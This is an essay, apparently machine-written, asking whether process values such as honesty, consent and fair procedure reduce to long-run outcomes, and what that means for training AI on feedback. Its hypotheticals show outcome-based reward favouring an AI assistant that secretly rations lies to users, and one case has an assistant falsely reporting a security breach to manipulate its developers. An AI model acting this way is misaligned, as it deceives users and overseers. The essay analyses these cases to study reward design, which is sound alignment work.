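# Do honesty, consent and fair procedure reduce to long-run outcomes? Process values and the design of feedback for AI

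## Process values, outcomes and three meanings of "reduce"

People judge how a result comes about as well as the result itself. Suppose two patients with the same infection take the same antibiotic and recover within a week. One patient's doctor explained the drug and its side effects, and the patient agreed to take it. The other patient distrusts antibiotics and would have refused, so his doctor told him the pills were vitamins, and he never finds out. Most people think the doctor who lied did something wrong, even though both patients recovered equally well.

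Honesty, consent and fair procedure are process values. They concern how a result comes about, so two cases with the same outcome can still differ in whether they respect these values. A common view is that process values matter only through their long-run effects. When doctors lie, for example, the lies tend to come out, patients stop trusting doctors, and some of them then die of treatable conditions. Developers now train AI systems on feedback, and if this view is right, a system trained on results over a long enough period should learn process values without anyone needing to teach them directly. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what it means for process values to "reduce" to outcomes, and people use the word for at least three different claims.

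### Process and outcome

The law professor Robert Summers used the term "process values" for standards by which a legal process can be good apart from any tendency to produce good results (*Ocenianie i usprawnianie procedur prawnych*, 2021, the Polish translation of his 1974 essay). His examples include citizens' participation in government, procedural rationality and humane treatment. He avoided the phrase "intrinsic value" because some philosophers take it to imply that a feature with such value cannot also be useful as a means, and he thought a feature of a process could be valuable in both ways. In medicine, too, telling patients the truth may well keep them coming back to the clinic, but that doesn't make it the only reason to tell them.

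Most philosophers contrast intrinsic value with instrumental value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, a hedonist thinks food and friends are instrumentally good because they help to cause pleasure, while pleasure is good in itself. A series of why-questions, like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helps to show where instrumental value ends and intrinsic value begins. Why is it good that the doctor told the truth? It is good because the patient will trust her next time. Why is that good? It means he will come in sooner when he is ill, and so suffer less. Most people stop asking around there. Someone who thinks honesty has only instrumental value believes its goodness must always be explained by something else, whereas someone who thinks it also has intrinsic value believes "because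 it was true" was already a good enough answer.

Here "outcome" means what happens after an act, not counting the act itself. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, however, the overall consequences of an action include the action. On that usage, the lie is part of the outcome, so the two patients' cases have different outcomes, and the claim that process values reduce to outcomes becomes close to trivial.

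The narrower usage leaves a real question open, but its boundary is still slightly unclear. The deceived patient's false belief about what he swallowed outlasts the act, so it could count as part of the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a consequentialist who counts more than pleasure and pain can hold that false belief is bad in itself, and so object to lying even when nobody suffers from it. "The same outcome" therefore has to mean the same in some stated respect, which for the two patients is their health.

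The long-run reply takes its sharpest form in act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would bring about more good on balance. Classic utilitarians, who held this view, said that breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people. The past fact that somebody promised does no moral work of its own. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, wrote the view as a formula:

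$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[v(s_{t+1})]$$

The total for each available act $a$ is the sum, over every later moment, of the expected value $v$ of the state of the world $s$ if the agent does $a$, multiplied by a discount $\gamma^t$. The best act $a^*$ has the highest total. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the immediate consequences count, and at 1 every later time counts equally. The horizon is how far into the future the counted effects reach. The sum starts with the state *after* the act, so the act gets no value of its own, which matches the narrow sense of "outcome".

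Card and Smith also formalized rule-consequentialism, on which an act is wrong if the rules with the best consequences forbid it. In this version, one chooses a policy, a general way of acting in every state. They remarked that it looks strikingly like the problem of reinforcement learning.

### Learning from feedback

Reinforcement learning is training by scores. The system finds itself in some state, takes an action, gets a number called the reward, and lands in a new state. The whole sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. In the notation of Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a trajectory $\xi$ of $T$ steps has the value

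$$U(\xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t)$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. Training changes the system so that trajectories with a high return become more likely. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, just as in the formula for act-consequentialism.

The discount factor $\gamma$ can determine whether training discourages a lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reassuring lie gains 1 point at once and loses 5 points ten steps later, when the patient finds out. The discounted return is $1 - 5\gamma^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about −0.74, so training discourages the lie. With $\gamma = 0.8$ it is about +0.46, so training encourages it. Training would also encourage the lie if the record ended after nine steps, because the loss would be left out. The long-run reply is attractive because some apparent indifference to honesty in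 a trained system could simply result from a short horizon. But if the patient never finds out, the 5-point loss never occurs, and training encourages the lie whatever the value of $\gamma$.

The reward $R(s_t, a_t)$ takes the action as an input, unlike the act-consequentialist's $v(s_{t+1})$, so a designer can penalize a lie at the moment it is told. That may work well, but it teaches the process value directly, which is unnecessary according to the long-run reply. That reply is about outcome feedback, a training signal computed from what happened after the act.

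For open-ended tasks such as conversation, designers can rarely write down $R$. One common method shows people two outputs, asks which is better, and fits a reward function to their choices. The fitting needs some assumption about how choices relate to value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual one, Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two outputs A and B this gives

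$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (U_A - U_B)}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better output. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is a coin flip. At $\beta = 1$, a person picks an output that is better by 2 points about 88% of the time. The developers work backwards from many such choices to the utilities that make them most probable. If nothing the evaluators can see sets A apart from B, their choices split about evenly and the fitted scores come out about equal.

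So what the evaluator sees matters a great deal. Someone who reads the doctor's words, knows what the pills were and dislikes lying will rate the doctor lower for the lie. The fitted reward then reflects a process value, even though the evaluator never considered the outcome. Someone who sees only the recovery charts can't penalize the lie. Evaluators can use comparisons to judge either the process or the outcome.

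The timing of the judgement is a separate matter. Foresight feedback judges an act by what the evaluator expects to result from it. Hindsight feedback comes after the evaluator has seen results, real or simulated. Utilitarians have long had a similar dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts J. J. C. Smart's example of a person who, in 1938, rescues a drowning man who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was right if judged by the consequences the rescuer could foresee, but wrong if judged by its actual consequences. Both judgements depend only on consequences. Similarly, hindsight lets an evaluator see more of an act's results, but it does not by itself reveal how the doctor got the patient to take the pills.

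### Justification, representation and learning

Someone who says that process values reduce to outcomes may mean that outcomes are their only justification, so that honesty, for example, matters only because of its effects. Classic utilitarians take this position on promises. It is a substantive moral thesis, and Summers, for one, rejected it.

The claim may instead be about representation, meaning that some ranking of outcomes gives the same verdict on every act as the moral view that values honesty. Philosophers call constructing such a ranking consequentializing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several have argued that any plausible moral theory can be consequentialized. If they are right, we learn very little about a theory from hearing it called consequentialist. These rankings often have to count the act itself, or even who did it, as part of the outcome.

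The third claim, about learning, is a prediction that a system trained on long-run outcomes would acquire the value. The practical version of the long-run reply needs this claim, and neither of the other two implies it.

Suppose that the claim about justification is true, and that lying to patients is wrong only because it wears down trust in medicine. Much of that harm falls on people who never met the liar, such as somebody in another town who hears a story about doctors and skips a screening. A hospital trains an advisory system on the recoveries of its own patients. When the system tells 100 patients the truth about a drug, 90 take it and recover, and 4 of the 10 who refuse it recover anyway, for a total of 94. When it calls the pills vitamins, all 100 take them and recover. The system therefore learns to lie, even though we have supposed that lying is wrong because of its outcomes. Following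 the same patients for thirty years might not help, because the person who skipped the screening is not in the hospital's records. A defender of the long-run reply can fairly answer that the record was too narrow. But the reply was that a long enough record would be sufficient, and the defender now needs one that also covers everybody the lie affects.

Being able to represent a value also does not guarantee that a system can learn it. Suppose an AI assistant promises a colleague to keep a document private and later finds that forwarding it would speed up a task. We can easily rank whole histories so that those with a broken promise come lower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a utility function over long sequences can express this preference, but a sum of step-by-step rewards cannot easily do so. When the assistant forwards the document, the reward $R$ depends only on the current state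 and the action. If the state does not include the promise, forwarding gets the same reward whether or not the assistant made a promise, so any penalty for breaking the promise also applies when there was none. An engineer can fix this by adding "promise outstanding" to the state, but must know beforehand that promises matter.

Even if the representation is rich enough, the data may not single out the right ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that prefers apples explains the purchases, but so does a degenerate one that assigns the value 1 to exactly that sequence. Similarly, records of an assistant that kept its promises and had contented colleagues fit both a ranking that values promises and one that values contented colleagues but is indifferent to promises nobody remembers. A ranking that values promises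 exists, as the claim about representation says, but scoring a system on contentment gives us no particular reason to expect the system to learn it.

The independence also runs the other way. Even if honesty matters in itself, a system could learn it from outcomes alone, provided that lies in its training data were nearly always discovered and had bad consequences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words just from imitating human text. If a chatbot stays honest through training on outcomes, its honesty may come from that text, so the question is how outcome feedback strengthens or erodes it.

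### Holding the outcome fixed

To help distinguish these claims in a concrete case, we can hold the outcome fixed, change the process, and ask whether the moral verdict changes and whether any available record of the outcome changes.

Summers used the moral half of this test. He imagined a small community, Bodea, where a criminal gang takes over the democratic legislature and passes a law that temporarily abolishes the police. The result is bad, and so is the process, if only because a self-interested minority is unlikely to make laws that are good for everyone. He then supposed that the gang's legislature passed good laws, and he still judged the process bad because it had displaced democratic government. But if those laws were the ones an elected legislature would have passed, Bodea's records of crime and income could be identical under either government. A survey of trust in government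 might differ, but only if the citizens knew the gang was in power.

If two cases deserve different verdicts but leave the same records, feedback computed from those records cannot teach a system to tell them apart, however long the outcomes are tracked. This holds whatever justifies the verdicts. A system can learn from records that do differ, but it may not learn what was intended. For example, if the only trace of a lie is a complaint, training can produce a system that avoids complaints. Adding a field for what the doctor actually said is always possible and may be a good idea, but that field describes the process rather than an outcome.

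A changed verdict is weaker evidence about justification than it may seem. The test resembles G. E. Moore's isolation test, in which we consider whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely by itself. Both tests rely on people's ability to imagine what the case stipulates, and readers who are told that a lie will never be discovered may still half expect that it will be. A consequentialist can therefore accept that the verdict changes and attribute it to habits formed in a world where lies are often discovered. The question about records is easier to settle because we only need to look at what somebody measured.

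Sometimes, too, nobody can tell whether two outcomes are the same. Summers thought that process values are especially important when people dispute the standards for a good result or cannot check the facts, because they can then judge the result only by the process that led to it. A jury that convicts on thirty-year-old testimony is a rough example. No later record will show whether the verdict was right, and an appeal court can do little more than review how the trial was run.

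## A lie that is never discovered: the case for long-run effects

The long-run reply is most convincing when it identifies harm that the liar overlooks. In the chapter *What Utilitarianism Is* of *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill admitted that a lie is sometimes convenient. But he argued that every departure from the truth, even an unintentional one, weakens "the trustworthiness of human assertion", and that social well-being depends mainly on people being able to believe each other. He also thought that lying weakens the liar's own feeling for the truth, which is among the most useful feelings to cultivate. Someone who weighs a lie's convenience only against the small harm to one listener misses both effects. AI developers now use much the same argument about their own systems.

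Fair procedure has a similar defence. The philosopher E. F. Carritt objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man if everyone thought him guilty and the hanging deterred enough crime. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) replied by describing the institution this would require, which he called "telishment". Its officials may arrange the conviction of an innocent man if they think society would benefit and there is a wave of similar crimes at the time. These officials are hard to check, because their work consists of deceiving the public. Other people can't tell whether a convict is guilty, or whether the officials will pick them next. Rawls thought it very unlikely that such an institution would do more good than harm. People who suspect the courts of framing the innocent also have less reason to give evidence, or to accept a verdict against them.

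The usual long-run argument for consent is that people tend to know their own interests best. A patient has a better idea than his doctor how much he would mind a scar or a month of nausea, so a doctor who asks first will usually choose treatments that suit her patients better. Asking also makes hospitals less frightening. In *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, Jussi Suikkanen (2024) cites Derek Parfit's point that if surgeons were free to take one patient's organs to save five others, we would be too anxious to see a doctor.

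These long-run harms are plausible, and a system trained over a long horizon could learn from them because distrust and fear have observable effects. But the harms mostly arise because people discover or suspect what happened, so a lie or broken promise that nobody will ever discover is a harder test of whether honesty reduces to long-run outcomes.

### A promise nobody else knows about

Rawls discussed a secret promise that a son makes to his dying father about the estate. Suppose the father wanted the money to go to his sailing club, but the son gives it to a hospital that will do more good with it. The father is dead, the club wasn't expecting anything, and nobody trusts promises any less. An act-consequentialist counts a large gain for the hospital's patients and a smaller loss for the club, but doesn't count breaking the promise as a harm in itself. On this view, the son was obliged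 to give the money to the hospital despite his promise.

A utilitarian might answer that the son could let it slip one day, or that he'll find his next promise easier to break. Those effects are real, but they vary from person to person. On this account, a discreet son with firm habits would have almost no reason to keep his word, yet most of us think he is as bound as anyone. W. D. Ross, whose objections Rawls was answering, had used a secret promise to make this point. Ross also doubted that one broken promise does much damage to the practice of promising, even when people hear about it. He argued that some gain will outweigh the value of the practice, however great that value is.

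Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, accepted this implication. In *The Methods of Ethics* he allowed that an act might be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and he added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret too. Like nearly all act-consequentialists, though, he did not want people to decide everything by calculation. Brad Hooker's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003, revised 2023), lists the usual reasons. People rarely know what their acts will lead to, and finding out can take more effort than the decision is worth. They make mistakes, often in their own favour. Others may stop trusting them after learning how they decide. Most act-consequentialists therefore recommend ordinary rules such as "don't lie" for everyday decisions, while keeping consequences as the standard of what is right. If the son calculates anyway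 and gets it right, he has done the right thing by that standard.

### Justifying a practice and justifying an act

Rawls tried to defend a form of utilitarianism that avoids this result. He distinguished between justifying a practice, such as punishment or promising, and justifying an act within it. If a boy asks why J is in jail, the answer is that J robbed a bank. If he asks why people put each other in jail at all, the answer is that it keeps everyone safe. The judge considers what J did, while the legislator considers the effects of having the law. Utilitarian reasons apply to the legislator's question, and a good legislator would not let judges jail people whenever it seemed useful.

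Promising works in the same way, according to Rawls. People make promises so that others can plan around them, so whoever promises must give up the option of reconsidering whether keeping the promise is useful overall. The practice does allow excuses, and the son might be able to plead that keeping his word would have had extremely severe consequences. But if he says only that breaking it was best on the whole, Rawls thought we would wonder whether he knows what a promise is. Similarly, a chess player may argue that the game would be better with different rules, but that doesn't entitle him to play by them halfway through a match.

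Rawls thought people miss this distinction because they hold what he called the summary view of rules. On this view, people decide each case by its consequences, notice that similar cases keep coming out the same way, and adopt a rule to save time. The rule is a summary of past results and has no authority of its own. The jurist John Austin came close to this view when he described moral rules as "handy abridgments" of many particular considerations. He thought we should set the rule aside in unusual cases and calculate again.

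A system trained on scores for single acts learns rules of roughly this kind. If lies scored badly in most of its training conversations, it will tend to avoid lying. But because the tendency came from those scores, further training can reverse it wherever lies score well, as undiscovered lies often do.

### What general acceptance of a permission would do

Rule-consequentialists explain differently why the secret broken promise is wrong. Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) is one of the main modern defences of the view, which he restates in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. People internalize a rule when they become disposed to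 follow it and to react when others break it. Hooker looks at new generations because adults who grew up with a prejudice would find it hard to unlearn, and he doesn't want that difficulty to count in favour of keeping the prejudice.

Suppose a moral code lets people break a promise whenever nobody will find out. By assumption, nobody ever catches anyone using the permission. But everyone grows up with the code and knows that others did too. The dying father therefore knows he can't rely on his son's promise, so he either sends for a lawyer and two witnesses or dies worrying. This harm arises because everybody knows about the permission, even if nobody discovers a broken promise, and it affects even fathers whose sons would have kept their word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shelly Kagan on the general point that a rule can affect people's happiness merely because they think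 about it.

This is a much better answer to the undiscovered lie than Mill's, but it relies on comparing two imaginary societies. If few people actually accept the permission, the harms of its general acceptance never occur. A reader of Hooker can still see what is wrong with the son's act, but a learner trained on results would have no data on those harms.

Philosophers also disagree about whether trust would survive in a society where everyone decided each case by its consequences. D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi argued that it would break down, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. If Singer and Lewis are right, the rule-consequentialist case against secret lies is weaker, because people could trust each other without a rule that forbids such lies. Other critics object to making the case depend on such facts at all, because they think some moral rules hold whatever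 human beings are like.

### Collapse, rule-worship and incoherence

An older objection is that rule-consequentialism collapses into act-consequentialism. Someone could amend the rule "keep your promises" by adding "except to the dead, when nobody else knows and breaking the promise does more good". If following the amended rule has better results, a rule-consequentialist seems committed to preferring it. The same reasoning applies wherever breaking a rule would do more good than following it, so after enough amendments the rules require exactly what act-consequentialism requires.

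Hooker replies that people have to learn the code and live among others who have learned it. If a rule has many exceptions, people will be tempted to think that one applies when it merely suits them. Others will know this and rely on them less. Complicated codes are also harder to teach. In Hooker's invented example, a simple Code A has an expected value of $n$ once people accept it, and a more complicated and demanding Code B has $n + 5$. Teaching subtracts 1 from Code A's value and 7 from Code B's, which leaves A with $n - 1$ and B with $n - 2$, so the simpler code is better. If teaching Code B subtracted 5 instead of 7, Code B would be better. The reply is therefore strong against endless lists of exceptions. Against a single short exception for promises to the dead, it depends mostly on the loss of assurance, since the exception would be easy to teach.

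Critics have also accused rule-consequentialists of rule-worship, meaning they would follow a rule even when the result is disastrous. Hooker answers that the best code would include a rule to prevent disaster, even if that means breaking other rules. If the only way to reach a nuclear power plant in time to switch it off is to take somebody's car without permission, this rule requires you to take it. It applies only when far more is at stake than usual, so it doesn't permit lies for slightly better results. Hooker concedes that the rule is vague, particularly about how bad things must get before it justifies a lie, and how much worse before it justifies harming an innocent person.

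The disaster rule doesn't help with the son's promise, because breaking the promise would do only somewhat more good. If rules matter because of the good they do, it seems odd to follow one when it does less good. Alex Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* (2016), reports the complaint that this is "rather arbitrary" and almost incoherent. Hooker replies by describing Sue, whose basic moral motive is to do what she can defend impartially. She thinks she can defend following impartially justified rules, and she believes that rule-consequentialism best accounts for those rules. Maximizing the good is not her overriding aim, so she doesn't contradict herself when she keeps a promise even though breaking it would do more good.

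Suikkanen thinks this shows only that Sue is coherent, not what reason she has to follow the rule when breaking it would be better. He reports that Rajczi reworked the reply as an account of her reasons, but found that Rajczi still asserts those reasons without explaining them.

Hooker's reply also creates a problem for anyone who wants to reduce honesty to outcomes. He says it works best if the argument for rule-consequentialism does not start from the goal of producing good consequences. He prefers to argue that the theory fits our considered moral convictions better than its rivals do and gives those convictions an impartial justification. But then our convictions about honesty are part of the evidence for the theory, so we don't derive them from outcomes alone.

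Suikkanen's own answer combines act- and rule-consequentialism. An agent should bring about the best outcome, but the value of an outcome can depend partly on whose act it is. Well-being counts for everyone, and it is also good relative to an agent that she acts from a virtue. A character trait counts as a virtue if it passes two tests taken from Hooker. It must have good consequences for people generally in a favourable environment, where others have it too, and be desirable for the agent and those around her in actual circumstances. Trustworthiness plausibly passes both.

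He tests the theory on cases where following the best code would not produce the best result. In one case, you have promised to take your two children to the park, but your neighbour's three children would enjoy the trip slightly more in total. Keeping the promise exhibits trustworthiness, which outweighs the small difference in enjoyment. In another case, ten people have fallen off a ship, and the ten people on deck could save them all by throwing one lifejacket each. Under a code that everybody followed, you might have to throw only one. But the other nine do nothing, and the value of doing your fair share is far smaller than the value of nine more lives, so you should keep throwing.

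The verdict in the son's case depends on how much acting from trustworthiness is worth compared with what the hospital could do with the money. Suikkanen does not specify this weight. He says the hybrid turns into act-consequentialism if the weight is very low and into rule-consequentialism if it is very high. He would set it by checking the theory's verdicts against our moral convictions. Because the hybrid also values the act itself, a designer training a system on it would have to score acts as trustworthy or not and choose a weight for them, instead of leaving the system to learn trustworthiness from outcomes.

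### A thousand conversations

The collapse objection has a close counterpart in machine learning, which an invented example can show. An AI assistant has 1,000 conversations. In each one it can tell a lie that gains 1 point, perhaps because the user goes away happier. Users' trust in the assistant is worth 5,000 points. Trust survives 99 lies, but by the 100th lie enough stories are going round that it disappears completely. If the assistant tells $k$ lies, the total is

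$$V(k) = \begin{cases} k & \text{if } k \le 99 \\ k - 5000 & \text{if } k \ge 100 \end{cases}$$

| Policy | Gain from lies | Loss of trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lie 99 times | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Lie 100 times | 100 | 5,000 | −4,900 |
| Always lie | 1,000 | 5,000 | −4,000 |

Suppose the developers score each conversation by how much it changes the total when it happens. The first 99 lies score 1 each. The 100th scores −4,999, and every later lie scores 1 again because there is no trust left to lose. An assistant that always lies therefore earns a reward for 999 of its 1,000 lies. If the score covers only what happens within the conversation, the assistant earns a reward for all 1,000.

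Act-consequentialism has a version of the same problem even when all the effects are known. If the assistant lies 1,000 times and trust is lost, one fewer lie would not have saved it. Given the other 999, each lie made things better by 1 point, although together the lies made things worse by 4,000 points.

A learner that starts by always lying and changes its behaviour gradually may also get stuck, because cutting its lies from 1,000 to 100 lowers its total from −4,000 to −4,900. Only the next cut restores trust.

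Scoring whole policies, much as rule-consequentialists do, avoids these problems. If a developer adds up the reward over all 1,000 conversations, honesty scores 4,000 points more than always lying, so the long-run reply is right about that comparison. But the policy with the highest total is to lie exactly 99 times. Stated as a rule, this is "don't lie, except when you have told fewer than 99 lies so far", which is the kind of amended rule that the collapse objection is about. A longer horizon doesn't change the result, because the total already includes every effect of every lie.

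Preventing the assistant from counting wouldn't be enough. Suppose it can choose only a single probability of lying, which applies to every conversation. The best choice is about 7%, which earns roughly 69 points on average. At that rate it tells about 70 lies, and it reaches 100 lies less than once in 2,000 attempts.

### What would restore honesty

Honesty scores best if the only policies available are "never lie" and "always lie". It falls behind again if we add "lie in every twentieth conversation", which produces 50 lies and 50 points. For people, there is a factual reason to keep the list of rules short, because children can learn only a limited number of fairly simple rules. An AI system also has limits on what it can learn, but they may not rule out lying every twentieth time. If the developers remove that policy because it is dishonest, they are choosing honesty themselves rather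 than deriving it from outcomes.

A penalty for learning complicated rules would also make honesty win, provided that the penalty for learning to ration lies is at least 100 points larger than the one for learning honesty. Hooker's version of this penalty reflects the difficulty of teaching a code to human beings, who have to learn it afresh each generation. In a footnote to his definition, he excludes generations that come after any new development that makes complex codes much easier to internalize. An AI system could be such a development, because it may learn to ration its lies with little difficulty, and its developers can then copy it without teaching it again. If trust starts afresh after every 1,000 conversations, rationed lying gains 9,900 points over 100 rounds, while the penalty for learning it is subtracted only once, so a longer horizon makes honesty less likely to win. Developers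 could subtract points for complexity in every round, but they would then be choosing the size of the penalty, and they would need to know what they wanted it to achieve.

Uncertainty about the threshold makes a better case for long-run effects. Suppose the assistant does not know how many lies it takes to destroy trust, and every number from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely. Each lie gains 1 point and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, an expected loss of 5. With $k$ lies, the expected total is $k - 5k = -4k$, so the best policy is never to lie. This argument relies on real ignorance about how people respond to lies, so it is closer to a fact about outcomes than a short list of rules is.

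But the assistant must also be unsure whether the first few lies are safe. If it knows that the threshold is somewhere from 51 to 150, it does best by telling 50 lies. Training reduces this uncertainty, because a learner that sometimes loses the users' trust and sometimes keeps it over many rounds can work out roughly where the threshold is. Developers could prevent this by making the threshold unpredictable, for example with random audits and a heavy penalty for any lie they find. That may be sensible, but the penalty would then come from the developers rather than from the users' loss of trust.

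A rule-consequentialist would also object that the users in the example don't know the policy. If they did, they might stop trusting the assistant at once, and the policy would then score $99 - 5000 = -4901$. Hooker and several other rule-consequentialists require moral rules to be suitable for public knowledge, which would exclude secretly rationed lying. Outcome feedback has no such requirement, so if users never learn the policy during training, rationed lying keeps its 99 points, just as Sidgwick's secret exceptions keep their benefits. To change that, the developers would have to tell users how the assistant behaves, or score each policy as if users knew.

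## One killing to prevent five: duties that depend on who acts

Developers could penalize every lie as a loss in itself, whether or not it causes harm, so that a secret lie counts as much as one that makes the news. With a large enough penalty, rationed lying would no longer be worthwhile. But sometimes telling one lie prevents several others, and by this count, telling it is then better. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem using examples of killing.

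The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* takes an example from Christopher Howard in which the mafia will kill five innocent strangers unless you kill a sixth. Suppose the threat is credible, nobody will ever learn what you did, and no gang will try this again. If you kill the sixth person, one person dies instead of five, yet many people think you should refuse.

### Side constraints and the charge of paradox

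In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted two ways of caring about rights, a contrast Brown (2011) discusses in *Consequentialize This*. One is to minimize the total number of violations. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it keeps the utilitarian's method and changes only what we count. The other is to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations. If killing one person were the only way to prevent five other killings, minimizing violations would require you to kill that person, but a side constraint would forbid it.

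Side constraints are usually agent-relative, meaning they give different people different aims. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, uses lying as an example. "See to it that as few people as possible lie" gives everybody the same aim, whereas "See to it that you don't lie" gives me an aim about my lies and you an aim about yours. An agent-relative constraint is therefore a duty not to do something yourself, even when doing it would prevent others from doing more of it.

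Samuel Scheffler argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that such constraints look paradoxical. If killing is so objectionable, it seems strange for morality to forbid a killing that would prevent five others. The person who would be killed to save the five has a right to life, but so does each of them.

One answer is that we have a special responsibility for what we do that we don't have for what we allow others to do. Bernard Williams defended a view of this kind. Critics reply that it makes you sound more concerned with your own innocence than with the five people who are about to die. Howard prefers an explanation based on the victim, whom you would be treating as a mere means to saving the others. Frances Kamm similarly appeals to inviolability, the status of a person whom others may not sacrifice. As S. Andrew Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*,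 a murderer violates people but can't change whether they are inviolable, so we couldn't produce more inviolability by killing someone, though the five might fairly answer that they would rather be alive.

Schuessler compares moral responsibility to bookkeeping. In his view, everyone's truthfulness is equally valuable, but each person has a separate moral account. If you could have prevented someone's lie only by lying yourself, their lie doesn't go on your account. This avoids implying that your honesty is more valuable than other people's. But Scheffler can still ask why we should keep separate accounts when a shared one would mean fewer lies.

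None of these answers depends on the killing having worse effects. Anyone who accepts one of them thinks the killing is wrong even though fewer people die, so we can't expect to learn what is wrong with it by counting deaths over a longer period.

### What a count of killings or lies would show

Suppose you would have to kill the sixth person today to stop the gang from killing the five tomorrow. Other people in the city will commit 200 killings over the next thirty years, whatever you do.

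| Record ends | Killings if you kill | Killings if you refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 1 | 0 |
| Tomorrow night | 1 | 5 |
| In thirty years | 201 | 205 |

Refusing to kill has the better result only in the shortest record, which ends before the five die. At every later date, killing the one means four fewer deaths. A system trained on this count would learn to refuse if its horizon were one day and to kill if it were thirty years. The results differ clearly in this case, but they favour the act that the constraint forbids. The undiscovered lie was hard to learn from for a different reason, which is that it left no trace in the results.

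A defender of long-run effects may object that giving in to threats encourages more of them. It often does, and that is a good reason to refuse. But whether to refuse would then depend on how gangs respond. If refusing made them more violent, the same reasoning would support killing the sixth person, whereas a side constraint forbids the killing either way.

Lies work the same way. Suppose an AI assistant in a call centre learns that five salespeople are each about to falsely tell a customer that a discount ends tonight. The assistant can stop them by falsely telling them that head office is listening to their calls. If the developers subtract a point for every lie anyone tells, the assistant loses 1 point by lying and 5 by staying honest.

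They could instead subtract points only for the assistant's own lies. It would then lose 1 point by lying and none by staying honest, as the constraint requires. But this works only when someone else would tell the other lies. Suppose a fault will make the assistant lie to five customers tomorrow. Its developers have ignored its honest warnings, but they would take it offline if it falsely reported a security breach. The false report would lose it 1 point today and avoid losing 5 tomorrow, so the scoring favours the false report.

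Discounting tomorrow's lies by a factor $\gamma$ could change this. The false report loses 1 point and honesty loses $5\gamma$, so honesty scores higher only if $\gamma$ is below 0.2. If the report would prevent $n$ lies, $\gamma$ has to be below $1/n$. For honesty to score higher however many lies are at stake, $\gamma$ has to be 0, which means ignoring the future. A longer horizon therefore makes this duty harder to learn, contrary to the long-run reply.

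### Building the act into the outcome

Consequentializers such as James Dreier and Douglas Portmore think they can capture these duties in a ranking of outcomes. Dreier's method, which Brown quotes, is to take the features of an action that are relevant under a theory and "build them into the consequences".

If the theory forbids breaking promises, the relevant feature of an act is whether it breaks a promise. An outcome includes this feature only if we count the act as part of the outcome. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen calls this broad notion the comprehensive outcome, which includes both how things end up and how somebody chose that result. He calls the narrow notion, which includes only how things end up, the culmination outcome. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she wouldn't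 rush to take it herself, even though she would end up in the same chair. In the call centre, the culmination outcome of the assistant's lie is that five customers hear the truth about the discount. The comprehensive outcome also includes the false claim about head office.

Once outcomes include acts, we can rank outcomes with broken promises below outcomes without them. This explains why it is wrong to break a promise when nothing else is at stake, but it doesn't yet give us a constraint. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can break a promise to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. If broken promises are bad in themselves, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his.

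The usual solution is to let different people rank the same outcomes differently. A bystander should prefer that only Abe breaks his promise. Abe is specially responsible for his own promises, so he should prefer to keep his even though Bert and Carl will then break theirs. If each person ought to bring about the outcome they should most prefer, Abe ought to keep his promise.

The ranking also has to depend on the time. The assistant with the fault has to treat its lie today as worse than all five of tomorrow's, even though all six are its own. When it chooses again tomorrow, it has to treat tomorrow's lie as the one that matters most. S. Andrew Schroeder points out that a non-consequentialist may find this hard to believe, since the lies may be morally alike in every other way.

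We still have to decide how much worse the agent's present lie is than any other. If it counts as 10 and every other lie as 1, the assistant won't lie to prevent five lies, because $-10$ is worse than $-5$, but it will lie to prevent eleven. This may suit people who think a duty not to lie can give way when enough is at stake. For an absolute duty, Dreier gives the forbidden act what he calls lexical priority, which means we first compare outcomes by whether the agent does the forbidden act and consider everything else only to break ties.

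An even quicker method is to take every act the original theory permits and rank its outcome above the outcomes of all the alternatives the theory forbids. The encyclopedia calls this the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot. It reproduces the theory's verdicts, but we can use it only if we already know them. Portmore instead adjusts his judgements about acts and about what people should prefer until they fit together, and is willing to give up some of the original verdicts.

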